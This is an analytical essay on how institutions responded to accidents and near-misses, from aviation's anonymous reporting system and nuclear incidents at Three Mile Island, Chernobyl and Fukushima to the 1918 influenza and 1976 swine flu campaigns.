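On 1 December 1974, a TWA Boeing 727 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, near Washington, when it hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. AeroSafety World's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’* recounts that the controller had cleared the crew for the approach 44 nautical miles from the airport, on a route without clearly defined minimum altitudes. The crew assumed they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately, but that altitude applied only to a later part of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded that the pilots and controllers had misunderstood each other's responsibilities.

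Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. They learned how close they had come only after landing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The pilots reported the incident through a programme United had recently started to encourage crews to report safety problems anonymously. The airline warned its other pilots, and CALLBACK's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) says that someone also notified the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator. But there was no established way to spread the warning quickly, and *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* confirms that other airlines never heard about it.

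Poor communication between airlines was part of the problem, but the NTSB also found that the FAA had known for several years about pilots' and controllers' confusion over terminology and had not resolved it. A better reporting system would have given the FAA another reason to act, though the agency might still not have acted.

After the crash, which killed 92 people, the FAA required airlines to install ground-proximity warning systems, told controllers to give altitude restrictions on such approaches, and announced a national programme for reporting incidents. United had changed its own instructions after its crew's escape, but instructions changed nationwide only after the crash. The earlier escape probably still affected how people explained the crash, because it is difficult to blame one careless captain when two crews from different airlines make the same error at the same place. United's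 reporting programme also offered a remedy, since it had shown that pilots would report their own close calls.

### How the reporting system works

Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the FAA, which can suspend their licences. In August 1975, the FAA therefore agreed to pay NASA, which has no power over pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976.

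A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it and, if it describes a continuing hazard, alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. They remove anything that could identify the reporter and add the account to a database that researchers and accident investigators can search. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of the report. It also publishes lessons from the reports in a monthly bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

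Reynard (1983), who directed the system, described two protections for people who file reports. Under the first, if a pilot inadvertently breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, even if it learns of the violation in another way. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. The second is a separate regulation that bars the FAA from using the reports themselves to punish anyone, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

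Immunity matters because the person who knows most about a near-miss is often the one who made the error. After a crash, investigators will find the wreckage and recordings. But if a crew narrowly misses a mountain in cloud, perhaps nobody else knows, and without immunity, saying nothing is safest for their careers.

In its first quarter, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins. Reports later rose from about 3,000 to 32,000 a year, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). By 1996, according to CALLBACK, the ASRS had received more than 338,000 reports without a breach of confidentiality. Pilots sent about 95 per cent of the reports received in March of that year.

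These figures show that people trust the system, but they do not measure danger, because a rise in reports could mean more near-misses or more willingness to admit them. *CALLBACK* states with certainty that the system has saved lives. That is plausible, but cockpit warning systems and better training also improved safety over the same period, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the reporting system.

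The ASRS has run for fifty years, so it passes the test of durability. It is also well aimed, because it addresses the failure to pass on warnings. It is an unusual case for the test of enforcement, because reporting is voluntary but the limit on what the regulator may do to those who report is binding.

Other fields have copied the idea. CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) lists American military reporting systems that cover bird hazards, parachute malfunctions and naval cranes. Shrishak's *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) proposed a similar system for AI. The nuclear industry had no effective equivalent in 1977, when a malfunction at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio gave early warning of the accident at Three Mile Island.

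### Near-misses with nuclear war

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy went on television to announce a naval blockade, and for almost a week the public knew that war was possible. The crisis also exposed how slowly the two governments communicated, since Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's messages proposing a settlement.

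After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up the hotline, a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. In August, together with Britain, they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline addressed the danger that the crisis had revealed. No court could make either side use it, but both did, starting with the Middle East war of 1967, and successive governments have modernised it. The treaty is binding and has lasted, but it has less to do with that danger, since it reduced radioactive fallout and still allowed tests underground. The three powers had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, so the crisis probably hastened an agreement that was already possible.

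The Cuban missile crisis was very public, but part of it was secret. On 27 October 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The story became widely known only in 2002, too late to influence the policies of 1963.

The false alarms of the following decades had less effect. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars and found no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced false warnings of an attack, and bomber crews started their engines. The military moved its testing to a separate facility, replaced the faulty equipment and added checks on the data. Journalists and Congress learned of both alarms, but neither alarm led to a treaty or an independent body to record such incidents.

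The Soviet missile alarm of 26 September 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s. Satellite data indicated five American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently set off the sensors. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open centres for notifying each other of missile launches, but American senators had proposed such centres before the alarm.

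Secrecy leaves even the number of near-misses in doubt. The Pentagon has claimed no more than 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons, but the journalist Eric Schlosser thinks that count omits important events (*Interview with Eric Schlosser*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). In 1961, a bomber carrying two nuclear bombs broke up over North Carolina. Drollette, the *Bulletin*'s executive editor, quotes Defense Secretary Robert McNamara telling officials in 1963 that the country had escaped an explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". The document recording his remark was top secret, so this description of a vulnerable near-miss could not alarm the public.

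People outside an organisation can more easily demand a response when a near-miss is public, but the false alarm of 1979 shows that publicity isn't enough. The Cuban missile crisis lasted for days and frightened the two leaders who could sign an agreement, whereas officers resolved the false alarms in minutes. The military could reasonably present the false alarms as evidence of resilience, because its human checks had worked, and few outsiders had enough information to contest this.

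The ASRS needs much less public attention. It sends reports of close calls to analysts who did not cause them and can compare them with others. A misread clearance looks like a slip until analysts find twenty at the same airport, which suggests a bad chart. Nuclear rivals would find such a system much harder to build, because each has reason to hide its weaknesses from the other. Petrov also had no immunity. He later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm.

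## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor in the control room, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The cooling water around the core heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping.

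The operators misjudged how much water the reactor held because they relied on the level in a connected tank, which steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed up even as the reactor lost water. Thinking there was too much water, they cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes, they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, so there was little heat to remove and the core was unharmed.

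This near-miss supported both readings that Dillon and Tinsley describe. The crew had found the fault, which suggested resilience, but the reactor was at low power by luck. Two engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, saw the vulnerability. In memos over the next five months, they asked the company to tell its other customers not to cut back the emergency pumps in such an event. Colleagues worried about side effects, the question went unanswered, and the company sent no warning. An inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, had his own concerns about Davis-Besse and finally got a meeting with two commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident at Three Mile Island.

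Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the Three Mile Island accident. Utilities reported malfunctions to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but no office there had the job of comparing the reports and making other plants act on them.

### The accident and the regulator's response

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the same sequence began in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island, this time at 97 per cent of full power. A light on the control panel went out, showing only that the control system had sent the signal to close the relief valve. The operators thought the valve had closed, but it stayed open for more than two hours. They cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do when the water level looked high. About half the core melted, but the containment building held and little radiation escaped.

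In *Three Mile Island*, a history sponsored by the NRC, Walker (2004) concludes that people nearby had good reason to be frightened because the authorities kept giving them conflicting information. About 140,000 people left their homes. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a utility that plays it down, had opened in more than 600 cinemas twelve days before the accident, and reporters constantly compared the two.

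Earlier accidents at American reactors, such as a partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966 and a fire that disabled safety systems at an Alabama plant in 1975, had attracted much less attention. By 1979, Americans were already bitterly divided over nuclear power. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's argument that an event has more effect when confidence in existing policy is already declining.

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 and blamed people and organisations more than equipment. The operators were badly trained, the control room was confusing, and neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had passed on what they knew from Davis-Besse. The industry was relieved that the commission did not propose a moratorium on new plants, and opponents of nuclear power found many of their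 complaints confirmed. Within seven months of the accident, most parties had an account of the cause that they could accept. Boin and colleagues would expect this to make reform easier.

The NRC stopped licensing new plants to operate for almost a year. In 1980, it issued a long list of requirements, many of which addressed specific failures in the accident. Plants had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was really open, retrain their operators, redesign confusing control panels and put an engineering adviser on every shift. The NRC also created an office to analyse operating reports from all plants. The office's first director, Carlyle Michelson, had warned before the accident that a small leak could mislead operators about the water level.

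Reform of the NRC itself was more limited. The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more authority.

Plants also needed workable plans for evacuating people within about ten miles. This requirement helped keep the Shoreham plant on Long Island from ever operating commercially. The plant was ready by the mid-1980s, but the county and state governments refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989, the utility agreed to give up the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion.

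### How INPO works

Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident, although no law required it. They could copy the US Navy, which had been running reactors under strict training and inspection since the 1950s. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the navy's first nuclear submarine.

In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive explains that plants send INPO data on everything from single components to the number of events in a month. INPO turns the data into indicators, so a company can compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry. Inspection teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and watch people work. If they find a serious gap, INPO writes it up as an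 area for improvement. The company responds with a plan, and inspectors later check whether it worked.

INPO then gives the plant an overall grade and presents it to the company's chief executive. Chief executives also meet every year and learn how their plants compare. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), they have to defend their decisions and results to each other, and one executive took INPO far more seriously than any other organisation he dealt with. INPO doesn't publish the grades. Confidentiality makes people more candid, much as it does in aviation's reporting system, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

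The grades have financial consequences through insurance. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. According to INPO, every organisation licensed to build or run an American commercial reactor has been a member continuously.

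Devanney attributes the utilities' cooperation to the Price-Anderson Act, under which every reactor operator pays a share when damage from one accident exceeds the responsible plant's own insurance. He calls this a "suicide pact", which seems overstated for 1979, when the share was at most $5 million per reactor. The utilities had more to fear from the public and the regulator, who might close everyone's reactors after another accident. Camacho similarly describes the founding premise as the belief that a single accident could ruin every nuclear company.

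The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* notes that the industry oversees INPO, yet has given it the authority to press any company to change. Such a body could easily be too lenient with its members. The case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO was not, but that it relied on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant losing money under that order, INPO's president told the utility's directors that their senior managers were at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

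### Whether plants became safer

In 1980, the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in a year of operation. By 1990, it had fewer than two, and in recent years most reactors have had none. Each shutdown puts stress on equipment and is a chance for something else to go wrong, as at Davis-Besse. Reactors also became more reliable, producing 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979.

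It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. The NRC's new rules took effect at the same time, operators gained experience with machines that had been new in the 1970s, and competition in electricity markets later rewarded plants that ran without interruption. Camacho cites a 1998 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. But all American plants joined INPO, so there are no similar plants outside it to compare them with.

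The indicators can also miss a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the cooling water. The plant had looked good on the NRC's indicators. The NRC had considered ordering an early shutdown to inspect for cracks, but then let the plant run for several more weeks. The plant had better training and better communication with other operators than it did at the time of its first near-miss 25 years earlier, but it still came close to an accident.

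The response to Three Mile Island nevertheless passes all three tests. The NRC's rules have the force of law, and insurers support INPO's standards. Both addressed the training, instruments and communication that had failed. Both still worked in 1989, and most of the requirements remain in force today. The accident also seems to have caused at least some of the change. Nuclear rules were getting stricter throughout the 1970s, so some of the NRC's changes would probably have come anyway, but there is little sign that utilities were about to accept inspection by their competitors.

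Camacho found that only one of the nine firms in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to a framework designed for large reactors. The NRC's chairman has argued that the industry's safety culture is strong enough to justify fewer federal inspections, and he has described INPO as far more intrusive than his agency. This reasoning is risky if new companies stay outside INPO. Peach Bottom suggests that INPO's influence even over its members depends partly on the NRC, which is now withdrawing.

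### Did the accident end reactor building and turn the public against it?

Orders for new American nuclear reactors collapsed around 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident that is often blamed for stopping construction. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, fewer than 30 in 1974, and only 13 from 1975 through 1978. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

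The earlier boom in reactor orders relied on below-cost prices and forecasts of electricity demand that proved far too high. As Walker recounts, General Electric agreed in 1963 to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to attract other buyers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they gave up fixed prices. Utilities then had to pay the full cost just as growth in electricity demand began to slow. In 1974, the government projected that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* puts average consumption that year at the equivalent of about 500.

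Construction begins some years after an order, so the earlier drop in orders would have reduced American construction starts around 1980 even without Three Mile Island. Csereklyei's finding that the accident had a very large negative effect on starts may partly reflect that drop. The accident probably did make a recovery less likely, because the new requirements raised costs and delayed unfinished plants.

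The poll figures people quote as evidence that the accident turned a favourable public against nuclear power often come from different questions. Walker reports that in 1956, 69 per cent of Americans had "no fear" of a nuclear plant in their community, and that in 1960, 64 per cent agreed that atomic power should produce electricity and 6 per cent disagreed. Pollsters in the 1970s asked whether the country should build *more* plants. A person could be comfortable with nuclear electricity in principle and still think the country had enough reactors, so putting these answers on one graph would exaggerate the decline.

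In 1994 the sociologists Rosa and Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls, which makes it possible to compare similar polls from before and after the accident. Before it, about 60 per cent of people were in favour of building more plants and 30 per cent were against. Just after it, the public was evenly split at about 45 per cent each. Other polling from the same period found that the share of people without an opinion fell from over 20 per cent to under 10 per cent. Those figures cannot come from the same poll, because 60 and 30 leave only 10 per cent undecided. Some polls offer "not sure" as an answer and others record it only when people volunteer it, which can easily produce a gap of this size.

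People were warier of plants near their homes. In Gallup polls, opposition to a plant within five miles rose from 45 per cent in 1976 to 60 per cent in April 1979. Nearly half the public had thus objected to living near a reactor before Three Mile Island, when most people supported building more of them.

The accident changed public opinion by around 15 percentage points on each question. Support for new plants recovered somewhat within months, fell again after the publicity around the Kemeny report, and by the early 1980s a stable majority opposed them. But public opinion cannot explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1975, when most Americans still wanted more of them.

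### From concealment to two treaties

The Soviet nuclear industry also had early warnings, as the American industry had at Davis-Besse. The RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, was unstable at low power. *Chernobyl Is Still a Current Event, Forty Years Later* (Hinderstein, 2026) explains that small groups of specialists knew this, but the authorities suppressed the information, even from the operators. An RBMK near Leningrad had damaged part of its core in 1975. In 1983, tests in Lithuania revealed that inserting the control rods, which should stop the reaction, could briefly speed it up. The designers promised changes but had not made them by 26 April 1986, when operators at Chernobyl ran a reactor at low power for a safety test and then pressed the shutdown button. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear cooperation, later listed the failure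 to learn from operating experience among the critical causes of the accident.

The Soviet government did not tell other countries about the accident. On the morning of 28 April, workers at the Forsmark plant in Sweden detected high radiation and at first suspected their own reactor. Swedish officials worked out that the source was probably in the Soviet Union and asked Moscow, which admitted the accident that evening. The delay mattered because people can protect themselves from radioactive iodine if they take ordinary iodine early enough. Poland gave it to more than ten million children, but only after its own instruments had detected the fallout.

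On 5 May 1986, leaders of the seven largest Western economies called for a treaty requiring countries to report nuclear accidents. On 14 May, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a similar proposal for an international system of prompt warning. Government experts met at the IAEA in Vienna in July and drafted two treaties in four weeks. In late August, Soviet scientists gave a surprisingly frank account of the Chernobyl accident at another meeting there. The IAEA's member states adopted both treaties on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

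### What the treaties require

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. The government concerned must immediately tell the countries at risk, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, where and when. It must then supply any information that would help them limit the harm. Governments may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

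The companion treaty, on assistance, requires less. A country that needs help may ask for it, and the countries it asks must quickly decide whether they can give any and on what terms, but they are not obliged to help. The IAEA passes on requests and helps to coordinate the response.

Neither treaty has inspectors or penalties. A government that wants to hide an accident can decide for itself that the release was too small to matter abroad. Countries can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a government may opt out when it joins, and several of the most important nuclear powers did.

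An incident in 2017 illustrates the weakness. That autumn, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear fuel reprocessing plant. Russia denied that the plant was responsible, and no government ever reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so the duty to notify may not have applied. But outsiders could not determine whether it had, because they lacked the information a notification would have provided.

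Governments took eight more years to agree on a treaty about the safety of the reactors themselves. By then, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about old Soviet reactors in countries with little money and weak regulators. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires members to have a regulator separate from any body that promotes nuclear power, to assess the safety of their plants and to prepare for emergencies. A government that cannot make a plant safe should close it as soon as practical, but may consider the country's energy needs when setting the date.

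Members enforce these duties only by reviewing each other's reports. Each government regularly reports on its own plants, the others send questions, and they all discuss the answers in Vienna. The NRC and INPO wrote the *Ninth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2022), the American report for one round of these reviews. A government that gives poor answers faces some embarrassment, mostly in private.

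### Operators and reactor design

Plant operators also created an international version of INPO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. Its first president was William Lee, who had been INPO's first chairman. Teams from other countries inspect members' plants, and the members share reports of malfunctions. But WANO has less power than INPO because no regulator like the NRC backs it and its members don't all depend on a common insurer.

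The most concrete changes after Chernobyl were to the reactors themselves. Soviet engineers modified the fuel and control rods to make the remaining RBMKs more stable, and made the shutdown system much faster. The seven RBMKs still running, all in Russia, have these improvements. Lithuania closed its two RBMKs in 2004 and 2009 because the European Union made this a condition of membership. Ukraine closed the last working reactor at Chernobyl in 2000, after Western governments promised it money. Both countries accepted a costly safety measure because they wanted something that other states controlled. The 1994 treaty offered no such incentive.

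Chernobyl's score depends on which response one judges. The notification treaty is legally binding, so it narrowly passes the enforcement test. It addresses concealment well and has lasted forty years, but concealment was only part of the danger that Chernobyl revealed, and the treaty does nothing to prevent an explosion. The assistance treaty has also lasted but requires very little of governments. The 1994 convention addresses prevention, but its duties are so general that a government can comply without changing much. The reactor modifications and closures pass all three tests, but they covered only Soviet designs. Together, these measures responded strongly to one bad type of reactor but less strongly to the risk that any government might neglect safety and conceal the result.

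### Did the IAEA make the speed possible?

Some writers on international agreements argue, with good reason, that the treaties were completed in five months mainly because the IAEA already existed. The Soviet Union was already a member, so it didn't have to attend a conference called by its rivals. The IAEA had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers in the same building, and both blocs had worked with them for almost thirty years. Building a new organisation would have taken longer than negotiating the treaties.

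But the IAEA also existed in 1979, and no treaty followed Three Mile Island. The agency responded by revising its voluntary safety standards and, from 1982, sending expert teams to plants whose governments invited them. Little radiation had crossed any border, so other governments had no reason to demand more. An existing organisation can speed up an agreement that governments want, but this comparison is no evidence that it can persuade them to seek one.

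The IAEA's earlier preparation probably mattered at least as much as its existence. It had published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents that cross borders in 1985. The experts who met in July 1986 could start from these texts and turn much of their content into obligations. This is what Kingdon meant by a ready remedy. The Limited Test Ban Treaty also suggests that preparation matters. After years of it, the final talks took less than two weeks, even though no international agency hosted them.

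The treaties were also easy to accept. A government that promises to report accidents has to do almost nothing until it has one, and Gorbachev wanted to repair the damage that the concealment had done to his reputation for openness. The 1994 treaty, negotiated through the same agency, might have required expensive changes to reactors, and it took much longer and came out vaguer. The IAEA probably saved months or even years in 1986, but the light obligations and the existing drafts seem just as necessary to the quick agreement.

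### Fukushima

The later accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant helps to test these explanations. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off outside power to the plant. The reactors shut down, but their fuel still needed cooling. Bratt (2012) recounts in *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident* that diesel generators took over until a tsunami flooded them, and that the backup batteries lasted only about eight hours. Three cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings. In 2008 the owner had calculated that a tsunami much higher than the sea defences was possible, but it ordered more research instead of acting. The memos about Davis-Besse had also failed to prompt action, although they followed a near-miss rather than a calculation.

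Fukushima and Chernobyl are both rated level 7, the maximum on the international scale for nuclear accidents. The IAEA was larger and more experienced after Fukushima than it had been in 1986. Yet in September 2011 its members adopted only a non-binding action plan, which encouraged countries to review their plants and accept more visits from inspectors.

Switzerland also proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required new plants to prevent radioactive releases that contaminate land for a long time, and existing plants to move towards the same standard. The United States and Russia, which both had many old reactors, opposed it. In 2015, the members turned the proposal into a declaration of principles with no legal force. An experienced agency, a grave accident and a worked-out text did not produce a binding rule when the remedy might be expensive for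 powerful members.

Fukushima was less severe than Chernobyl, despite having the same rating. It released perhaps a tenth as much radioactivity, and the wind carried most of it out over the Pacific. According to Bratt, the high rating reflected the number of reactors involved rather than deaths or injuries. Japan also notified other countries, as the 1986 treaty required, so the accident did not reveal the same gap in international law. These facts, rather than cost, may therefore explain some of the difference in response. But the European Union, which faced the same accident and was no closer to Japan, adopted a binding rule much like the Swiss proposal in 2014. It already had the power to make nuclear law for its members and a court to enforce it.

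National energy policies changed more visibly after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Germany closed its oldest reactors within days and decided that year to close the rest by 2022, though the last three did not shut down until April 2023. Switzerland and Belgium also decided to phase out nuclear power, and Italian voters rejected a plan to return to it. China suspended approvals for new plants during safety checks and later resumed them, while India continued to build.

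Bratt argues that the Fukushima accident mostly strengthened existing tendencies, and Germany's history supports this. A strong movement there had wanted a nuclear phase-out since Chernobyl. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on one in 2000, and Angela Merkel's government postponed it only in 2010. Belgium also had a phase-out plan before 2011. Switzerland fits less well, because a vote there in February 2011 supported replacing the old reactors, and the government reversed course within three months.

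These phase-outs are binding, but it is debatable whether they are well aimed. Fukushima showed that a plant without power for cooling can melt down. Closing every reactor removes that danger, but it is a very expensive way to do so in a country without tsunamis, where better protection for the backup generators might have removed most of the risk. Germany has completed its phase-out, while Belgium's parliament repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

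Japan's safety rules after Fukushima can more plausibly be called a strong response. The old regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its replacement issued binding standards in 2013 on tsunami defences, backup power and severe accidents, and no reactor could restart until it met them. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors Japan had before the accident had restarted. In November of that year, the regulator refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because an active fault might run beneath it. The rules address the failures at Fukushima, are enforced at great cost to the utilities, and have lasted more than ten years. The IAEA's action plan, a response to the same accident, is not enforced.

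## Pandemics from 1918 to COVID-19

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed far more people than every nuclear accident combined, but governments never agreed on an influenza treaty in response. Nobody knows how many people died. According to Our World in Data, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that 17.4 million people died, while Patterson and Pyle's 1991 estimate was between 24.7 and 39.3 million. In 2002, Johnson and Mueller put the toll at 50 million or more and thought it could be as high as 100 million. The world had about 1.8 billion people at the time of the pandemic, so it killed between 1 and 6 per cent of them.

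Much of this range comes from places with poor death records. In Japan, researchers who counted registered deaths got between 257,000 and 481,000. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, instead used population counts for each prefecture and estimated a population loss of about two million. Part of that loss may reflect fewer births rather than deaths, but the gap shows how much the estimates depend on the method.

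In the 1920s, the accepted death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic was about 21.5 million. According to Time, people believed roughly this number until the 1990s. Even this underestimate was about twice the number of soldiers who died in the First World War, so it can't explain the weak response.

### What influenza changed

In September 1918, Congress unanimously voted a million dollars for emergency doctors and nurses, but research money was harder to get. The following summer, Senator Warren Harding and Representative Simeon Fess proposed spending $5 million to find the cause of the pandemic. Wynning History's *A matter of life and death* (2021) describes an urgent editorial in a Pennsylvania newspaper. Its editors expected another wave that autumn and wanted the country to study and prepare for future epidemics. Congress never provided nearly that much money, and researchers relied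 on small grants, including some from the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, which had paid a great many death claims.

The influenza epidemic may have hastened the creation of Britain's Ministry of Health in 1919, but Britain would probably have had one within a few years anyway. According to *The flu that wasn't Spanish* (2018), a post on a British government history blog, the Cabinet had discussed the idea by the summer of 1917, before the epidemic. Members of the board that ran local government opposed it because they feared that losing the board's health work would break up the Poor Law, the old system of relief for the destitute, according to the Health Foundation's *Ministry of Health Act 1919*. The University of Exeter notes that influenza reached the War Cabinet's agenda only once.

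The new ministry did at least monitor influenza. In October 1919, the minister, Christopher Addison, told Parliament about a standing committee of medical officers on influenza and promised to send out advice on prevention before the winter (Hansard, 1919). Advice and monitoring are useful, but they do not meet the enforcement criterion.

Influenza had a clearer effect on the law in South Africa and New Zealand. It killed about 300,000 South Africans, most of them within a few weeks, and about 9,000 New Zealanders. Both governments held inquiries into the epidemic and then passed broad public health laws, South Africa in 1919 and New Zealand in 1920. South Africa's law created a separate department of public health and stayed in force until 1977. New Zealand's lasted until 1956. Both laws were binding, although they had little specifically to do with influenza.

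The League of Nations, founded in 1920, also set up a health body, but it acted quickly mainly because of typhus. The disease, spread by lice, was killing huge numbers of people in Russia and Poland after the war, and Western governments feared that refugees would carry it further. In 1920 the League created an Epidemic Commission to fight typhus, and over the next three years it built its permanent Health Organisation. When governments revised the International Sanitary Convention in 1926, they added epidemics of typhus and smallpox, but not influenza, to the list of outbreaks they had to report to each other.

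### A disease without a known cause

In *America's Forgotten Pandemic* (1989), the historian Alfred Crosby was struck by how little Americans had written about the 1918 influenza afterwards, though it killed several times as many of them as the First World War did. The usual explanation is that the war overshadowed it. Honigsbaum (2013), in *Regulating the 1918–19 Pandemic*, argues that this neglects the role of wartime propaganda, which encouraged British civilians to bear the epidemic stoically. If he is right, people were silent partly because officials and newspapers had encouraged them to be.

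Doctors also did not know what caused influenza. In 1892, the German bacteriologist Richard Pfeiffer had announced that it was a bacterium, and many doctors still believed this in 1918. Some American doctors gave patients vaccines, but National Geographic's *The 1918 pandemic mistake that changed medicine forever* recounts that scores of vaccinated people died. Pathologists found less of Pfeiffer's bacterium than of other bacteria in patients' lungs, and they also found it in many healthy people. Late in 1918, American researchers sprayed a pure culture of it into volunteers' noses, and none of the volunteers became ill.

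The pandemic therefore discredited the accepted explanation of influenza without supplying another. Scientists in London did not isolate a human influenza virus until 1933. According to Nickol and Kindrachuk (2019), in *A year of terror and a century of reflection*, the reasons the 1918 strain was so deadly remained largely unknown until 2005, when researchers announced findings from a reconstructed virus.

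On Kingdon's account, the 1918 pandemic created poor conditions for reform because no remedy was ready. A legislator in 1919 who wanted to prevent the next pandemic had no specific measure to require. Closing schools and banning gatherings early was a partial remedy, and American cities that did so seem to have had fewer deaths, but researchers established this only in the 2000s. For decades before that, most experts thought the closures had made no difference.

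South Africa and New Zealand, however, passed their laws without knowing the cause of influenza. A country can create a health department, give it powers and require doctors to report cases before anyone has identified a virus. The failure to identify the virus therefore seems to explain the lack of rules about influenza better than it explains the lack of institutions.

### The 1976 swine flu campaign

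In February 1976, an army recruit at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of influenza. Laboratory tests showed that he and several other soldiers had caught a strain that normally infects pigs, and scientists believed it was related to the 1918 virus. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress quickly voted $135 million for it. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries from the vaccine.

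About 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December. The government then suspended the campaign because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysis that is usually temporary but can be fatal. The extra risk was about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. The virus had never spread beyond Fort Dix. The director of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that had recommended the campaign, lost his job.

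Unlike in the 1918 pandemic, scientists knew which virus caused the Fort Dix outbreak, manufacturers knew how to make a vaccine, and politicians could vividly picture what might happen because they remembered 1918. The speed of the response supports Kingdon's view that a ready remedy matters, but it also shows that having one can make a government too eager to use it.

A vaccination campaign that turns out to be unnecessary may not have been a mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a pandemic was 2 per cent and that a pandemic would have killed 500,000 Americans. The expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, far more than the vaccine's side effects caused. Judging officials only by the outcome repeats the error that Dillon and Tinsley found when people rated mission managers.

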